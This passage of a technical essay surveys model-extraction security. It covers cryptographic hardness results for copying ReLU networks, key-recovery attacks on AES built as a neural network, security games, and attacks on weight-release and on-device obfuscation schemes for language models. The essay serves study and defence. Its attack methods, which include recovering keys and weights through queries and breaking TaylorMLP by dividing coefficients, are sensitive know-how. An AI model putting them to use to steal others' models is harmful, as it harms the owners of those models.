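If every entry of $z$ is at least $\delta$ away from zero, the ramp produces exact bits. If any entry is closer, the penalty is at least 1 and the output is zero, as long as $f$ doesn't exceed 1 on inputs between bits. If it does, a larger penalty solves the problem. Either way, writing $\text{bits}(z)$ for the signs of $z$ as ones and zeros,

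$$F(z) = \max\Big(0,\; f(\text{bits}(z)) - \sum_j N_2(z_j)\Big).$$

The penalty contains no secret, so anyone who can query $f$ on bits can calculate $F$ on any real input. Querying real inputs therefore gives the attacker no more information than querying bits. The construction adds one hidden layer for the ramp and penalty and another for the outer maximum, which accounts for the $L+2$ layers in the theorem.

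An attacker could use an accurate copy of $F$ to break the pseudorandom function. For example, with 128 inputs and $\delta = 0.0001$, the penalty affects only about 2 percent of Gaussian inputs, and on the rest $F$ returns the pseudorandom bit. Suppose a copy has a mean squared error of at most 1/16, and the attacker rounds its outputs to the nearest bit. Each wrong bit means a squared error of at least 1/4, so at most a quarter of the bits can be wrong. The attacker would predict the pseudorandom function correctly at least 72 percent of the time, when nobody should be able to do noticeably better than 50 percent.

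How many layers this takes depends on the assumption one accepts. The decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption says that, in certain groups, nobody can efficiently tell $g^{ab}$ from a random element after seeing $g$, $g^a$ and $g^b$. If it holds, four hidden layers are enough for a pseudorandom function, so networks with six hidden layers are hard to learn. Assuming instead that learning with errors (solving linear equations that contain small random errors) is hard leads to the same conclusion for some fixed depth, which Chen, Gollakota and colleagues don't specify. A large quantum computer would break the first assumption but, as far as anyone knows, not the second. It is an old open question whether three layers of the kind of circuit used here can compute a pseudorandom function.

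An attacker who can't choose the inputs is in a weaker position. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues show that even networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn to a sufficiently small error from random Gaussian inputs, under the related assumption that learning with rounding is hard.

### Ciphers built as networks

An owner who wants a network of this kind could start from an ordinary cipher. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) study how to implement ciphers safely in neural networks in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, which first appeared in 2025 as *How to Securely Implement Cryptography in Deep Neural Networks*. Their intended uses include networks that decrypt their input or check that a user is authorised.

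A neural network implementation of a cipher is correct if it gives the cipher's output whenever the inputs are bits. Correctness doesn't determine what the network does with an input such as 0.3 or −7. The implementation is secure if real-valued queries reveal nothing about the key that queries with bits don't already reveal.

The natural way to build a cipher out of ReLU neurons is correct but insecure. AES begins by combining each input bit $x$ with a key bit $k$, giving 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Two neurons can do this:

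$$\max(0,\,x-k) + \max(0,\,k-x)$$

The result is correct when the inputs are bits. Over the real numbers, its graph is a V with its tip at $k$, so the key affects how the output responds to a small change in the input. Gerault and colleagues used these differences in response to recover the key of full AES-128 in every test, in time proportional to the key's length. The software published with *Deep Neural Cryptography* includes a sample run that recovers all 128 bits from 512 pairs of inputs. The attack still works if the network first clips its inputs to the range from 0 to 1, but it then uses 4,096 pairs.

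A longer key doesn't restore the lost security. Kim (2026), in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, reports fully recovering AES keys of all three standard lengths in tests on 1,000 random keys, with a number of queries that depends only on the number of rounds. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, say that the known attacks recover only the first round key, which is half of a 256-bit key. Their own attack finds the second round key of AES-256 in about $2^{39}$ queries. The two papers disagree about how hard the longer keys are to recover, but even $2^{39}$ queries is negligible next to the $2^{256}$ possible keys.

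Gerault and colleagues' repair is much like the construction with the ramp and penalty. As Shamir explains it, the network first passes each input through a step function that is 0 up to 1/3, then rises, and is 1 from 2/3 onwards. The network also computes a mask for each input, which is 0 when the input is 0 or 1, and 1 when the input is between 1/3 and 2/3, where the step function may not output a bit. (The formula on Shamir's slides is missing a factor of 3, so the mask as written would reach only 1/3.) The network adds up the masks, subtracts the total from each output, and replaces negative results with zero.

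For example, if one input is 0.9 and the others are bits, the step turns 0.9 into 1 and the mask is 0.3. Each output that should be 1 becomes 0.7, and the other outputs stay at 0. Anyone who knew the output for the corresponding bits could predict these values without the key. If one input is 0.5, all the outputs are 0.

The repair adds a fixed number of layers and a number of neurons proportional to the number of inputs and outputs. In the published AES benchmark, it increased the running time by 2.8 percent for a single block and 0.3 percent for batches of 10,000.

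The proof of security assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Kim and Lee found an input value that the rounded step fails to turn into a bit. They used it to recover the first round key of the protected AES-128 network, which is the whole key, in 128 queries. Such a value exists in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit formats, so higher precision doesn't remove the weakness. Forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1 before the step blocks this attack, but it remains an open question whether the whole construction can be proved secure in computer arithmetic. The networks in the 2022 hardness theorem rely on a similar step, so the same question applies to them.

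Shamir suggests using the repair more widely. He argues that protecting the key protects all the weights, because general extraction attacks don't distinguish a weight that stores a key bit from any other. This is convincing for attacks that depend on real-valued inputs. But the guarantee is only that real inputs are no more useful than bits, and an attacker may learn a great deal from bits. A repaired digit classifier would reduce every image to black and white, but its answers would still be good training data for a copy.

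### Networks that can be learned

An attacker who can send any real inputs and see the raw outputs can efficiently copy any ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided the weights and biases are not too large. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gives an algorithm for this. The paper rescales each neuron so that its outgoing weight is 1 or −1, then assumes that each neuron's incoming weight vector has norm at most $R$ and that no bias exceeds $B$. The algorithm almost certainly produces a copy with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on Gaussian inputs. The number of queries and the computing time are polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of neurons, $R$, $B$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

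Like the practical attacks, the algorithm follows a line through the input space and looks for changes in slope. The difficulty is that two or three neurons can switch very close together. For a single input, the network

$$\max(0,\,x-a) + \max(0,\,x-a-w) - \max(0,\,2x-2a-w)$$

is zero except for a small bump between $a$ and $a+w$. A search that repeatedly halves an interval, and keeps the half in which the slope has changed, can't find the bump, because the slope is zero on both sides of it. Finding it takes on the order of $1/w$ queries.

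Chen, Klivans and Meka prove that switching points crowd together in this way only when the neurons involved are so similar that fewer neurons can replace them with little error. The attacker therefore needs just one neuron from each set of similar ones. The algorithm divides the line into equal intervals, collects candidate neurons from the differences in slope between intervals, and finds the best combination by linear regression. The copy's parameters may differ from the victim's. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can recover all of the victim's parameters with a limited number of queries.

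The limits on the weights are necessary too. Without them, the owner could keep making the bump narrower, and so harder to find, while scaling up the output to keep the bump's contribution to the mean squared error the same. In the box network with 16 pixels, the owner would have to multiply the output by about $2^{64}$ to raise the all-zero copy's error to 1.

A second hidden layer makes hiding much easier. In a network with one hidden layer, the change in slope at a neuron's switching surface is the same along the entire surface. With two or more inputs, such a network can't be zero everywhere outside a box, because its bends extend to infinity. It can confine a bump to a thin slab, but a slab one shade wide still contains about one random image in 256, compared with one in $2^{128}$ for the box.

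*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that exactly copies networks in general position, meaning those without special coincidences among their weights. The result covers nearly all networks with one hidden layer and many with two (the "three-layer" networks of the title). The latter include most networks whose first hidden layer has fewer neurons than both the input and the second hidden layer. A typical 784-128-256-1 network meets this condition. The box network doesn't, because its first hidden layer has 48 neurons and its second has one.

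When attackers can choose their inputs, making a copy that is good on average is always feasible for networks with one hidden layer but, under the Diffie-Hellman assumption, sometimes infeasible for networks with six. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues left the cases of two to five hidden layers open in 2022.

### From the theorems to trained networks

Attackers have extracted trained networks with eight hidden layers, two more than the hardness theorem requires. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which establishes only that some networks of that depth are hard to extract and would hold even if every network trained so far were easy.

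Ordinary training is unlikely to produce networks that are provably hard to extract. Training means learning a function from examples of its inputs and outputs, which a pseudorandom function prevents. In an earlier version of his talk, Shamir says that attempts to train networks on AES plaintexts and ciphertexts have always failed. The networks memorised their examples but couldn't handle new inputs. An owner who wants a pseudorandom function in a network has to set the weights by hand.

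The theorem also gives no figure for any particular network. It rules out polynomial-time attacks as $d$ grows, but not a fast attack on a network with 784 inputs. A more definite claim is possible for a repaired AES network, because in exact arithmetic a good copy of it would break AES, but the strength of AES is itself a conjecture. Proving that any pseudorandom function exists would settle whether P equals NP. The theorem also averages over Gaussian inputs. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues can extend it to other symmetric distributions with independent inputs, but the pixels of a handwritten digit are not independent.

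Some hardness results need no unproven assumption but apply only to certain methods. A statistical query method uses only approximate averages over the data, as most training does. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues prove that no efficient method of this kind can learn all networks with two hidden layers from random Gaussian inputs. Their first proof relies on a hidden parity, which records whether a secret set of bits contains an odd number of ones. They concede that this example is not very convincing, because an attacker can discard the unclear inputs and find the secret set by solving linear equations. They therefore give a second proof, based on a function they believe is hard for other methods too.

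Jagielski and colleagues cite a result by Das and co-authors about networks that are closer to typical ones. The number of examples that statistical query methods need to learn a deep network with random weights grows exponentially with the network's depth. This is a reason to expect trained copies of such networks to have low fidelity, but the result doesn't cover attacks that solve for the weights directly.

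The positive results have similar limits. They too promise only polynomial time, and Chen, Klivans and Meka also average the error over Gaussian inputs.

### Equal counts, unequal difficulty

These limits matter less for judging the secret-bit count. The count depends only on $m$, $n$ and the number format, so it is the same for every network with a given architecture. Two such networks that differ greatly in difficulty are enough to show that the count doesn't measure difficulty, even if nobody would ever train one of them.

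The box network with 16 pixels has the architecture 784-48-1-1. The owner of an ordinary digit classifier with 48 hidden neurons can give it the same architecture by adding a second hidden layer of one neuron, setting that neuron's bias high enough to keep it active on every image, and subtracting the bias at the output. Both networks then have 37,681 weights and 49 hidden neurons. The query estimate for the classifier is based on the 2020 attack on the running example, which used about 23,000 queries per neuron.

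| | Digit classifier | Box network |
|---|---|---|
| Secret-bit count | 2,408,448 | 2,408,448 |
| Entropy, if the attacker knows the design | About 2.1 million bits for Gaussian weights | 128 bits |
| Queries for a nearly exact copy | About 1.1 million | About $2^{127}$ on average |
| Queries for a tiny average error on random images | At most about 1.1 million | None |

The count can also rank the easier of two networks as harder to extract. The running example has 6.4 million secret bits, more than two and a half times as many as the box network, yet Carlini and colleagues copied it almost exactly in less than an hour.

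A network that computes a pseudorandom function, such as AES, can prevent a copy from doing well even on average. AES uses sixteen identical substitution tables in each round, and the natural implementation needs 1,024 neurons for each table, or 16,384 neurons with 128 inputs each. An assessor who treats these neurons as a fully connected layer would count about 134 million secret bits in their incoming weights alone. But the AES standard determines all of these weights, and the only secret in the network is the 128-bit key.

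The owner could give the same architecture other weights, so that the first hidden layer does all the computation and the later layers pass its result on unchanged. A network with one hidden layer could compute the same function, so Chen, Klivans and Meka's algorithm could learn it. The secret-bit count would be the same as for the repaired AES network, whose outputs nobody knows how to predict if its arithmetic is exact.

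Replacing the count with the entropy would correct the size of the secret but make the ranking worse. The AES network has 128 bits of entropy, while the easy network could have millions. Entropy measures how much the attacker has to learn, but the AES network is hard to extract because computing the key from the network's outputs takes so long.

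## Definitions that compare two networks or two kinds of access

The game against a random function can't separate an ordinary digit classifier from one with a pseudorandom function attached. An attacker can tell either one from a random function within a few queries, although only the ordinary one is easy to copy. In other cryptographic games, the attacker has to tell two keys apart or produce something, such as a forged message. Other definitions compare two kinds of access to the same secret. All of these can be applied to neural networks, with mixed success.

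### Telling two known networks apart

A referee picks one of two networks, $f_0$ or $f_1$, at random and connects it to the oracle. An attacker who knows every parameter of both networks must then say which one was connected. This test, used earlier to compare a copy with its original, here defines security. The owner's choice between $f_0$ and $f_1$ is safe if no efficient attacker has a noticeable advantage over random guessing.

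If the owner trains two versions of the running example with different random choices, an attacker who has computed both networks' answers in advance can tell them apart with one query. If the service returns only labels, the attacker first looks for an image that the two networks label differently. This search requires no queries and is usually short, since the clothing classifiers that Jagielski and colleagues retrained disagreed on more than a third of random images.

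The choice is safe only if the two networks give the same output on every input that the attacker can find. If one is a rescaled and reordered version of the other, their outputs are always the same, and the attacker's advantage is zero after any number of queries (ignoring rounding). The choice can also be safe when the networks compute different functions. For example, let $f_0$ always return zero, and let $f_1$ return 1 only on bit strings that a cryptographic hash function maps to one particular value. If the network for $f_1$ handles real-valued inputs safely, even an attacker who has all the weights has no known way to find such a string.

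The result of this game therefore doesn't show whether a function is hard to copy. Two equivalent versions of the running example pass, even though Carlini and colleagues copied that network in less than an hour. The 16-pixel box network and a network that always returns zero fail, because an attacker who knows both can tell them apart with one query, yet an attacker without that knowledge can't feasibly find the box.

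*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* uses a related game for networks that someone has tampered with. The attacker changes a function $f$ into $f^*$, which differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, including a randomly chosen trigger. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to decide which pair it received. This defender is given the input to check, so it doesn't have to search for one, but it sees only one of the two functions.

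Indistinguishability obfuscation is the corresponding goal for published programs. An obfuscator rewrites a program without changing what it computes. It meets this definition if, for any two programs of the same size that compute the same function, no efficient attacker can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. The attacker has the code, not just oracle access, so the requirement is much harder to meet in general.

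It is easy for the running example because, for nearly all choices of its weights, equivalent versions differ only by scaling and permutation, so they have the same standard form. An owner who publishes the standard form reveals nothing about which version was the original, but gives every reader a working copy.

### True parameters or fresh ones

Another game tests whether a network's answers reveal anything about its parameters. The referee trains a network and lets the attacker query it, then ends the queries and shows the attacker either the true parameters or those of a second network, trained in the same way with new random choices. The attacker has to say which. An advantage of this game is that general knowledge, such as that most trained weights are small, doesn't help the attacker, because it applies equally to both networks.

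The problem is that the attacker can test the parameters it is shown. If it has raw outputs, it can run the parameters on one recorded input and check whether the output matches. With only labels, it needs a few more inputs. A fresh network that agrees with the true one on about 60 percent of random images, as the retrained clothing classifiers did, will match 20 recorded labels only about once in 26,000 attempts.

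For the same reason, a network that computes a good cipher such as AES loses this game after one query, even though nobody knows how to copy it. Someone who has one block and its encryption can try the key they are shown and check whether it gives the same result.

The box network passes. After a million queries, the attacker has almost certainly recorded a million zeros, which are consistent with the true parameters. The fresh parameters describe a box somewhere else, and they are also consistent with the zeros unless one of the queries fell inside that box, which has a chance of less than 1 in $10^{32}$. Yet a copy that always returns zero is almost perfect on random images. If the oracle stayed open, the attacker could tell which parameters it had been shown with one query in the middle of the box they describe, so the result depends on whether the oracle closes, which has little to do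 with copying.

The owner can make the running example pass by having the referee show either the true parameters or a random reordering of the same neurons. No query then helps the attacker tell which was shown. The ordering's roughly 716 bits all stay secret, but the attacker has no use for them.

### What the oracle alone would have revealed

Many owners can't keep their networks behind an oracle. They put a disguised version on customers' devices, or run a protocol in which the customer takes part in the computation. They then want to know whether this reveals more about the network than the oracle's answers would.

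Simulation turns this into a definition. Let $O(f)$ be the protected version of the network, and let $A$ be an attacker who receives it and outputs one bit, such as a guess about a weight. The protection is good if for every efficient $A$ there is an efficient simulator $S$, with only oracle access to $f$, such that

$$\big|\Pr[A(O(f)) = 1] - \Pr[S^f = 1]\big|$$

is negligible. Whatever the attacker can learn from the protected version, someone with the oracle alone could have learned too. For published programs, this is virtual black-box obfuscation.

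Barak and co-authors proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. They constructed a program that outputs a secret when its input is code that behaves like the program itself. Anyone who holds the obfuscated version can get the secret by running it on its own code, but someone with only oracle access has no such code to submit.

The definition is too easy to meet for the running example. A simulator can make three million queries, rebuild the weights as Carlini and colleagues did, and run $A$ on the result. Unless $A$ depends on the last few digits of the weights, it will behave as it would with the true weights. By this standard, an owner who publishes the weights in standard form has leaked almost nothing, since an efficient attacker could have obtained them anyway.

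Secure function evaluation allows a tighter comparison. The customer holds an input $x$, the owner holds $f$, and they run a joint computation from which the customer learns $f(x)$ and the owner learns nothing. One tool for this is homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data. The owner can count the runs, so the simulator gets exactly one answer per run. Carlini and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't hide what the predictions reveal about $f$, and that researchers working on such protocols often implicitly assume the predictions reveal little. Even with a perfect protocol, a customer could copy the running example in about three million runs.

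The guarantee also depends on how the customer behaves. Many protocols are secure only against semi-honest participants, who follow the rules but try to learn what they can from the messages. In *SEEK*, Chen and Fan (2022) found that in protocols combining homomorphic encryption with joint computation, a customer can secretly alter intermediate values and watch how the label changes. On ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, their method recovered a parameter with fewer than 50 queries on average and an average error below 0.03 percent. Recovering all of the network's roughly 12 million parameters at that rate would take hundreds of millions of queries. But the difficulty no longer grows with depth, and the attacker can recover the exact parameters, which is impossible through an ordinary oracle because of scaling. Protocols with security against malicious participants prevent this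 attack but require more computation and communication.

Even a protocol that meets its definition can make extraction easier, because it may compute a slightly different function. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, consider protocols whose numbers wrap around when they get too large, like a car's mileage counter. The wraparound creates sudden jumps in the output even if the network's activation function is smooth. They report using these jumps to recover all the parameters of such networks, at much lower precision than earlier attacks needed. A simulation proof would not reveal the problem if its oracle answered with the wrapped-around function, so the owner should ask for a comparison with the original network.

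### Released weights

*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives definitions, in the form of three games, for schemes in which an owner publishes altered weights. The owner turns the original weights $W$ into a released version $W'$, which users can run to get the same outputs within a tolerance. Some schemes deliberately make $W'$ slow so the owner can still sell the fast version.

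In the weight-recovery game, the attacker receives $W'$ and wins by producing weights close to $W$. Yang and colleagues call security in this game too weak for practical use and intend the game mainly as a way to show that a scheme is badly broken. In the running example, an owner could publish the 128 neurons in a random order, and the network would still work perfectly. The scheme would nevertheless be safe from weight recovery if success means matching the original position by position, since a guess at the order is right less than once in $10^{215}$ attempts.

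In the efficient-inference game, the attacker receives $W'$ and an input, and wins by producing the right output with less computation than one run of $W'$ takes. The limit has to be this tight because an attacker with more time could train a faster copy on the outputs of $W'$. Rounding the released weights to a coarser format would count as an attack if it saved time.

The weight-indistinguishability game is stricter. The attacker receives two sets of original weights, $W_0$ and $W_1$, trained on the same data, and the released version of one of them, and must identify which set it came from. Yang and colleagues argue that a good scheme should reveal nothing about the original weights. But the attacker can run all three networks on the same input and, if $W_0$ and $W_1$ give clearly different outputs, see which one the released version matches. A scheme that preserves the outputs therefore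 fails unless the time limit rules out even a single run or the two originals compute nearly the same function.

Yang and colleagues tested these ideas on TaylorMLP, a scheme for language models. According to *Taylor Unswift* (2024), which introduced it, nobody can reconstruct the original weights from the released numbers. The scheme protects layers whose outputs have the form

$$y_i = W_i \cdot \text{Act}(z + b) + c_i,$$

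where $\text{Act}$ is a smooth activation function. It replaces the activation function with a Taylor series around a point $z_0$, and publishes the coefficients

$$\Theta_{i,n} = W_i \odot \frac{\text{Act}^{(n)}(z_0 + b)}{n!},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies lists entry by entry and $\text{Act}^{(n)}$ is the $n$-th derivative. Several coefficients contain the same weight, which cancels when one is divided by another. What remains is an equation with a single unknown, so an attacker can solve for the weights one at a time.

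On six models, Yang and colleagues recovered between 99.76 and 100 percent of the protected weights to within 1 percent. The largest model had 2.8 billion protected weights, or about 45 billion bits in 16-bit storage. Recovering them took less than ten minutes on a computer with 20 processor cores and cost an estimated 22 cents.

They conclude that TaylorMLP fails the other two games as well. This follows for weight indistinguishability, because an attacker who can recover the weights can compare them with $W_0$ and $W_1$. It is less clear for efficient inference, because the proof assumes that one run of the slow version takes far longer than the whole recovery and a normal run together. TaylorMLP typically slows a model down by a factor of at most eight, and the recovery took minutes. But an attacker needs to do the recovery only once and saves time on every later run. If a normal run takes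 1 unit of time, a slow run 8 and the recovery 700, the attacker saves time overall after more than 100 runs. A definition that counts the total time of many runs would include this attack.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, use measurements to come closer to a simulation test. They study language models whose weights stay in a protected part of the device's processor, while an unprotected graphics chip does most of the computation with disguised weights. Their attack produced accurate copies of models protected by several published schemes of this kind. They then designed a stronger disguise, under which the attack's copies were on average no more accurate than those of an attacker with black-box access. They tested it only against their existing attack, which they didn't adapt to the new disguise, and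 say they don't claim general security.

### The extraction game

None of these definitions measures how easily an attacker can copy a network through its answers. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) makes a similar complaint about a different secret, the text on which a language model was trained. It proves that a model can do well in the usual distinguishing games and still be at risk of repeating its training text word for word, and proposes a separate measure based on the number of attempts this takes. For the network itself, the direct approach is a game that the attacker wins by producing a good copy:

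1. The referee draws a network $f$ at random, for example by running the owner's training procedure with new random choices.
2. The attacker receives some stated prior knowledge, such as the architecture or a set of images.
3. The attacker makes at most $q$ queries, receives a stated kind of feedback, computes for at most $t$ steps, and outputs a copy $g$.
4. The attacker wins if $g$ is close enough to $f$ on new inputs from a stated distribution.

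The referee has to draw the network at random because, for any fixed network, some program already has the right weights written into it and can attack perfectly without making any queries. A definition that covers every possible attacker includes that program, even if nobody knows which one it is.

A high chance of winning isn't necessarily the oracle's fault. The advantage should therefore be the improvement over the best attacker $B$ who has the same knowledge and time but no oracle:

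$$\text{Adv}(A) = \Pr[A \text{ wins with } q \text{ queries}] - \max_B \Pr[B \text{ wins with none}].$$

The security game for message authentication codes has nearly the same form. A forger collects tags for chosen messages, then has to produce a valid tag for a new message. Cryptographers don't need to subtract the success rate of guessing, because a blind guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds with probability only $2^{-128}$, whereas a guess at the label of a handwritten seven is usually right.

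A forger needs only one success, since a single forged payment order can do a lot of damage. By that standard the running example fails after two queries, because two nearby outputs are usually enough to predict a third on the same line. But one predicted output is of little use to a thief, so the extraction game requires the copy to be right on most inputs. Both games must use new inputs in the final test. Otherwise a forger could replay an old tag, and a table of recorded answers would count as a copy.

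### What earlier definitions contain

Published definitions include only some of these elements. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) describe an attacker who tries to get a close copy with as few queries as possible. They define two error rates, one over a test set and one over inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space, but no game, winning condition or advantage. Their results are still easy to interpret because the copies were so good. For example, they extracted a digit classifier from Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The classifier was a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested.

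*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) defines extraction as a game. The attacker knows the class of functions to which the victim belongs, makes up to $q$ queries, and wins if the copy's error is at most $\varepsilon$. An attack has confidence $\gamma$ if it wins with probability at least $\gamma$ against every function in the class. For a linear function of $d$ inputs, $d+1$ well-chosen queries give a perfect copy with confidence 1.

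The definition requires an attack to succeed against every function in the class, which rules out a program with one network's weights written into it. This requirement makes the definition better suited to describing attacks than security. For example, the class of networks with two hidden layers resists exact copying because it includes box networks, but this doesn't show that a digit classifier with the same architecture is hard to copy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also don't subtract a baseline, so a copy that the attacker could have made without the oracle counts as a success.

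Ozer and Yun (2026), in *Privacy*, lecture notes from an MIT course, count an attack as stealing only if it needs far fewer queries than the number of examples needed to train the model from scratch. Their simplest victim model is a line through the centre of a circle that divides the points on the circle into two classes. A learner needs on the order of a million random labelled points to find the line's angle to within one millionth. An attacker who chooses the points can halve the range of possible angles with each query, so needs only about 22 queries.

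The gap can be much larger. In another of their examples, each answer gives the parity of a secret subset of the $n$ input bits but is occasionally wrong. The fastest known way to find the subset from random examples takes close to exponential time, roughly $2^{n/\log n}$. An attacker who chooses the inputs can find it in polynomial time by comparing pairs that differ in one bit.

For language models, Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, define a "Knowledge Extraction Game" in which the attacker's advantage is

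$$\text{Utility after } B \text{ queries} - \text{utility before any queries},$$

where utility is the copy's performance on the victim's tasks. The attacker wins if the advantage exceeds a threshold. Dai and Dong say that the game mirrors earlier formulations, including those of Tramèr and colleagues and Chandrasekaran and colleagues, but the former has no game and the latter has no subtraction.

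Their baseline can overstate how much the oracle helps. Jagielski and colleagues trained an image classifier on a large victim's answers, and it beat the same network trained on public labels by only 0.6 percentage points. Compared with an untrained network, whose five best guesses would include the right label about 0.5 percent of the time, its advantage would be almost 94 points.

In Dai and Dong's game, the attacker also has to query whatever the copy is most uncertain about. Their defence exploits this rule by luring the attacker towards true but useless facts, such as obsolete medical theories. It reduced the copies' agreement with the victim by 6.2 percent on average. A defence that succeeds in this game might not work against an attacker who chooses queries by another rule.

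Zhou and colleagues put no such limit on the attacker's strategy. In their game, the attacker sees up to $T$ disguised versions of the weights and up to $B$ labelled examples, and wins if the copy's accuracy is within $\delta$ of the victim's. The attacker also starts with the public model from which the owner made the victim. If a little training on the labelled examples brings that model within $\delta$, the attacker wins without using the disguised weights. The winning condition lacks the black-box reference that Zhou and colleagues include in their experiments.

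*Model Privacy* (2025) notes that work on model stealing often lacks a theoretical foundation and standard evaluation criteria. The differences between these definitions support this claim.

### How the settings change the result

The advantage against the running example can range from about 0 to about 1. The first row of the table is based on the attack by Carlini and colleagues, and the other rows are estimates.

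| Prior knowledge | Feedback | Winning condition | Chance without the oracle | Chance with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 million raw outputs | Output within $10^{-7}$ on all but a billionth of random inputs | About 0 | About 1 |
| Architecture | 2 raw outputs | The same | About 0 | About 0 |
| Architecture and labelled digits | 10,000 labels | Same label on 90 percent of digits | About 1 | About 1 |
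| Architecture and unlabelled digits | 10,000 labels | Same label on 90 percent of digits | Depends on whether the attacker may label by hand | About 1 |

In the third row, the attacker can train a good classifier without help. If that classifier and the victim each label 98 percent of digits correctly, they agree on at least 96 percent. The advantage is therefore close to zero, although the attacker always wins.

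The last row shows why prior knowledge has to include what the attacker can buy. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) quote 4 cents per label from Amazon's labelling service, so labels for 10,000 digits would cost $400. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list an Amazon price of $0.0001 per prediction, so 10,000 queries would cost $1, and the oracle's benefit in this case is cheaper labels.

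Shafran and colleagues argue that this is typical of attacks that train a copy. In their experiments, having images like those in the victim's training data mattered more than how the attacker chose queries. They compare two attacks on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs that would cost about $2,400 to label. An attack that starts with no images needs 20 million queries, so it is cheaper than labelling only if each query costs less than $0.00012. For an attacker who has 3,000 suitable images, the limit is 80 cents per query. They estimate that a random input has only a 1 in 10 million chance of resembling a CIFAR-10 image, which helps explain why the first attack needs so many queries.

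Shafran and colleagues conclude that people often exaggerate the threat, because the attacker's costs are comparable to the owner's. This is reasonable for attacks that aim at accuracy, if the attacker can get labels elsewhere. It doesn't apply to attacks that solve for the weights, which the paper leaves out because such attacks usually need more queries. At $0.0001 per query, the three million queries for the running example would cost about $300, and the attacker would need no images of digits.

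The difficulty of extraction also depends on the kind of feedback the service gives. Tramèr and colleagues found that their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries when the service returned only labels. Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimate that most linear classifiers, which divide the input space with a single flat boundary, cost 9 cents to extract at Amazon's prices. If the service gives random wrong answers with a fixed probability, the cost rises 40-fold to $3.65, which is still unlikely to deter anyone. More informative feedback can make a whole class of models learnable. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and Moitra about low-rank language models, whose predictions have a certain simple structure. An attacker can learn any such model in polynomial time by querying the probability that the model continues a chosen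 text in a given way.

Shafran and colleagues explain that no defence can stop an attacker whose queries look just like customers' queries without also making customers' answers worse. This holds even if the owner adds monitoring to the settings and has the service refuse suspicious queries.

A fixed threshold for winning can also mislead. Suppose a copy must agree with the victim on 90 percent of inputs, and the best attacker without an oracle always reaches 89.9 percent. An attack that uses the oracle to add 0.1 percentage points then has an advantage of 1. If the threshold were 89 percent, its advantage would be 0. Reporting how close the copy gets to the victim with and without the oracle, for several numbers of queries, avoids this problem.

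### Why ordinary networks have no proof of security

A proof of security would have to put an upper limit on the advantage of every attacker. Part of such a proof is easy, because the earlier counting argument for exact recovery also works for approximate copies. After $q$ answers of at most $b$ bits, an attacker can end up with at most $2^{bq}$ different copies, and each is close to the victim with at most the probability of the best blind guess. Therefore

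$$\Pr[A \text{ wins with } q \text{ queries}] \le 2^{bq} \times \max_B \Pr[B \text{ wins with none}],$$

where $B$ now has unlimited time. If the best blind guess succeeds with probability $2^{-1000}$, an attacker needs about 300 answers from a ten-class classifier to be sure of winning.

The probability that the best blind guess succeeds is hard to calculate. It depends on how often training produces a network close to any given one, and no one has a precise enough mathematical description of trained networks to work that out. Experiments can't replace such a description. If an owner retrained the running example 1,000 times and a particular guess was never close, the owner could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the guess succeeds less than 0.3 percent of the time. That corresponds to about 8 bits, while one raw output has 64, and the owner would also have to rule out every other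 guess.

Even a good estimate would only limit attackers who have too few answers. Once they have enough, security depends on how long the computation takes. The usual way to prove a lower limit on that time is to show that any successful attack would also solve a problem that people believe to be hard. Someone can build a network around AES so that such a proof works, but nobody has found one for a network trained in the ordinary way to classify images. No such proof can exist for the running example at three million queries, because the attack has already succeeded.

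Proofs are possible under narrower assumptions, but they cover fewer attackers. Dai and Dong prove a lower limit on the share of queries that an attacker wastes on useless topics. Their proof assumes that the attacker's copy is at least as uncertain about those topics as about useful ones, and that the attacker asks about whatever the copy is most uncertain about. They acknowledge that the limit means less for attackers who choose their questions without using earlier answers.
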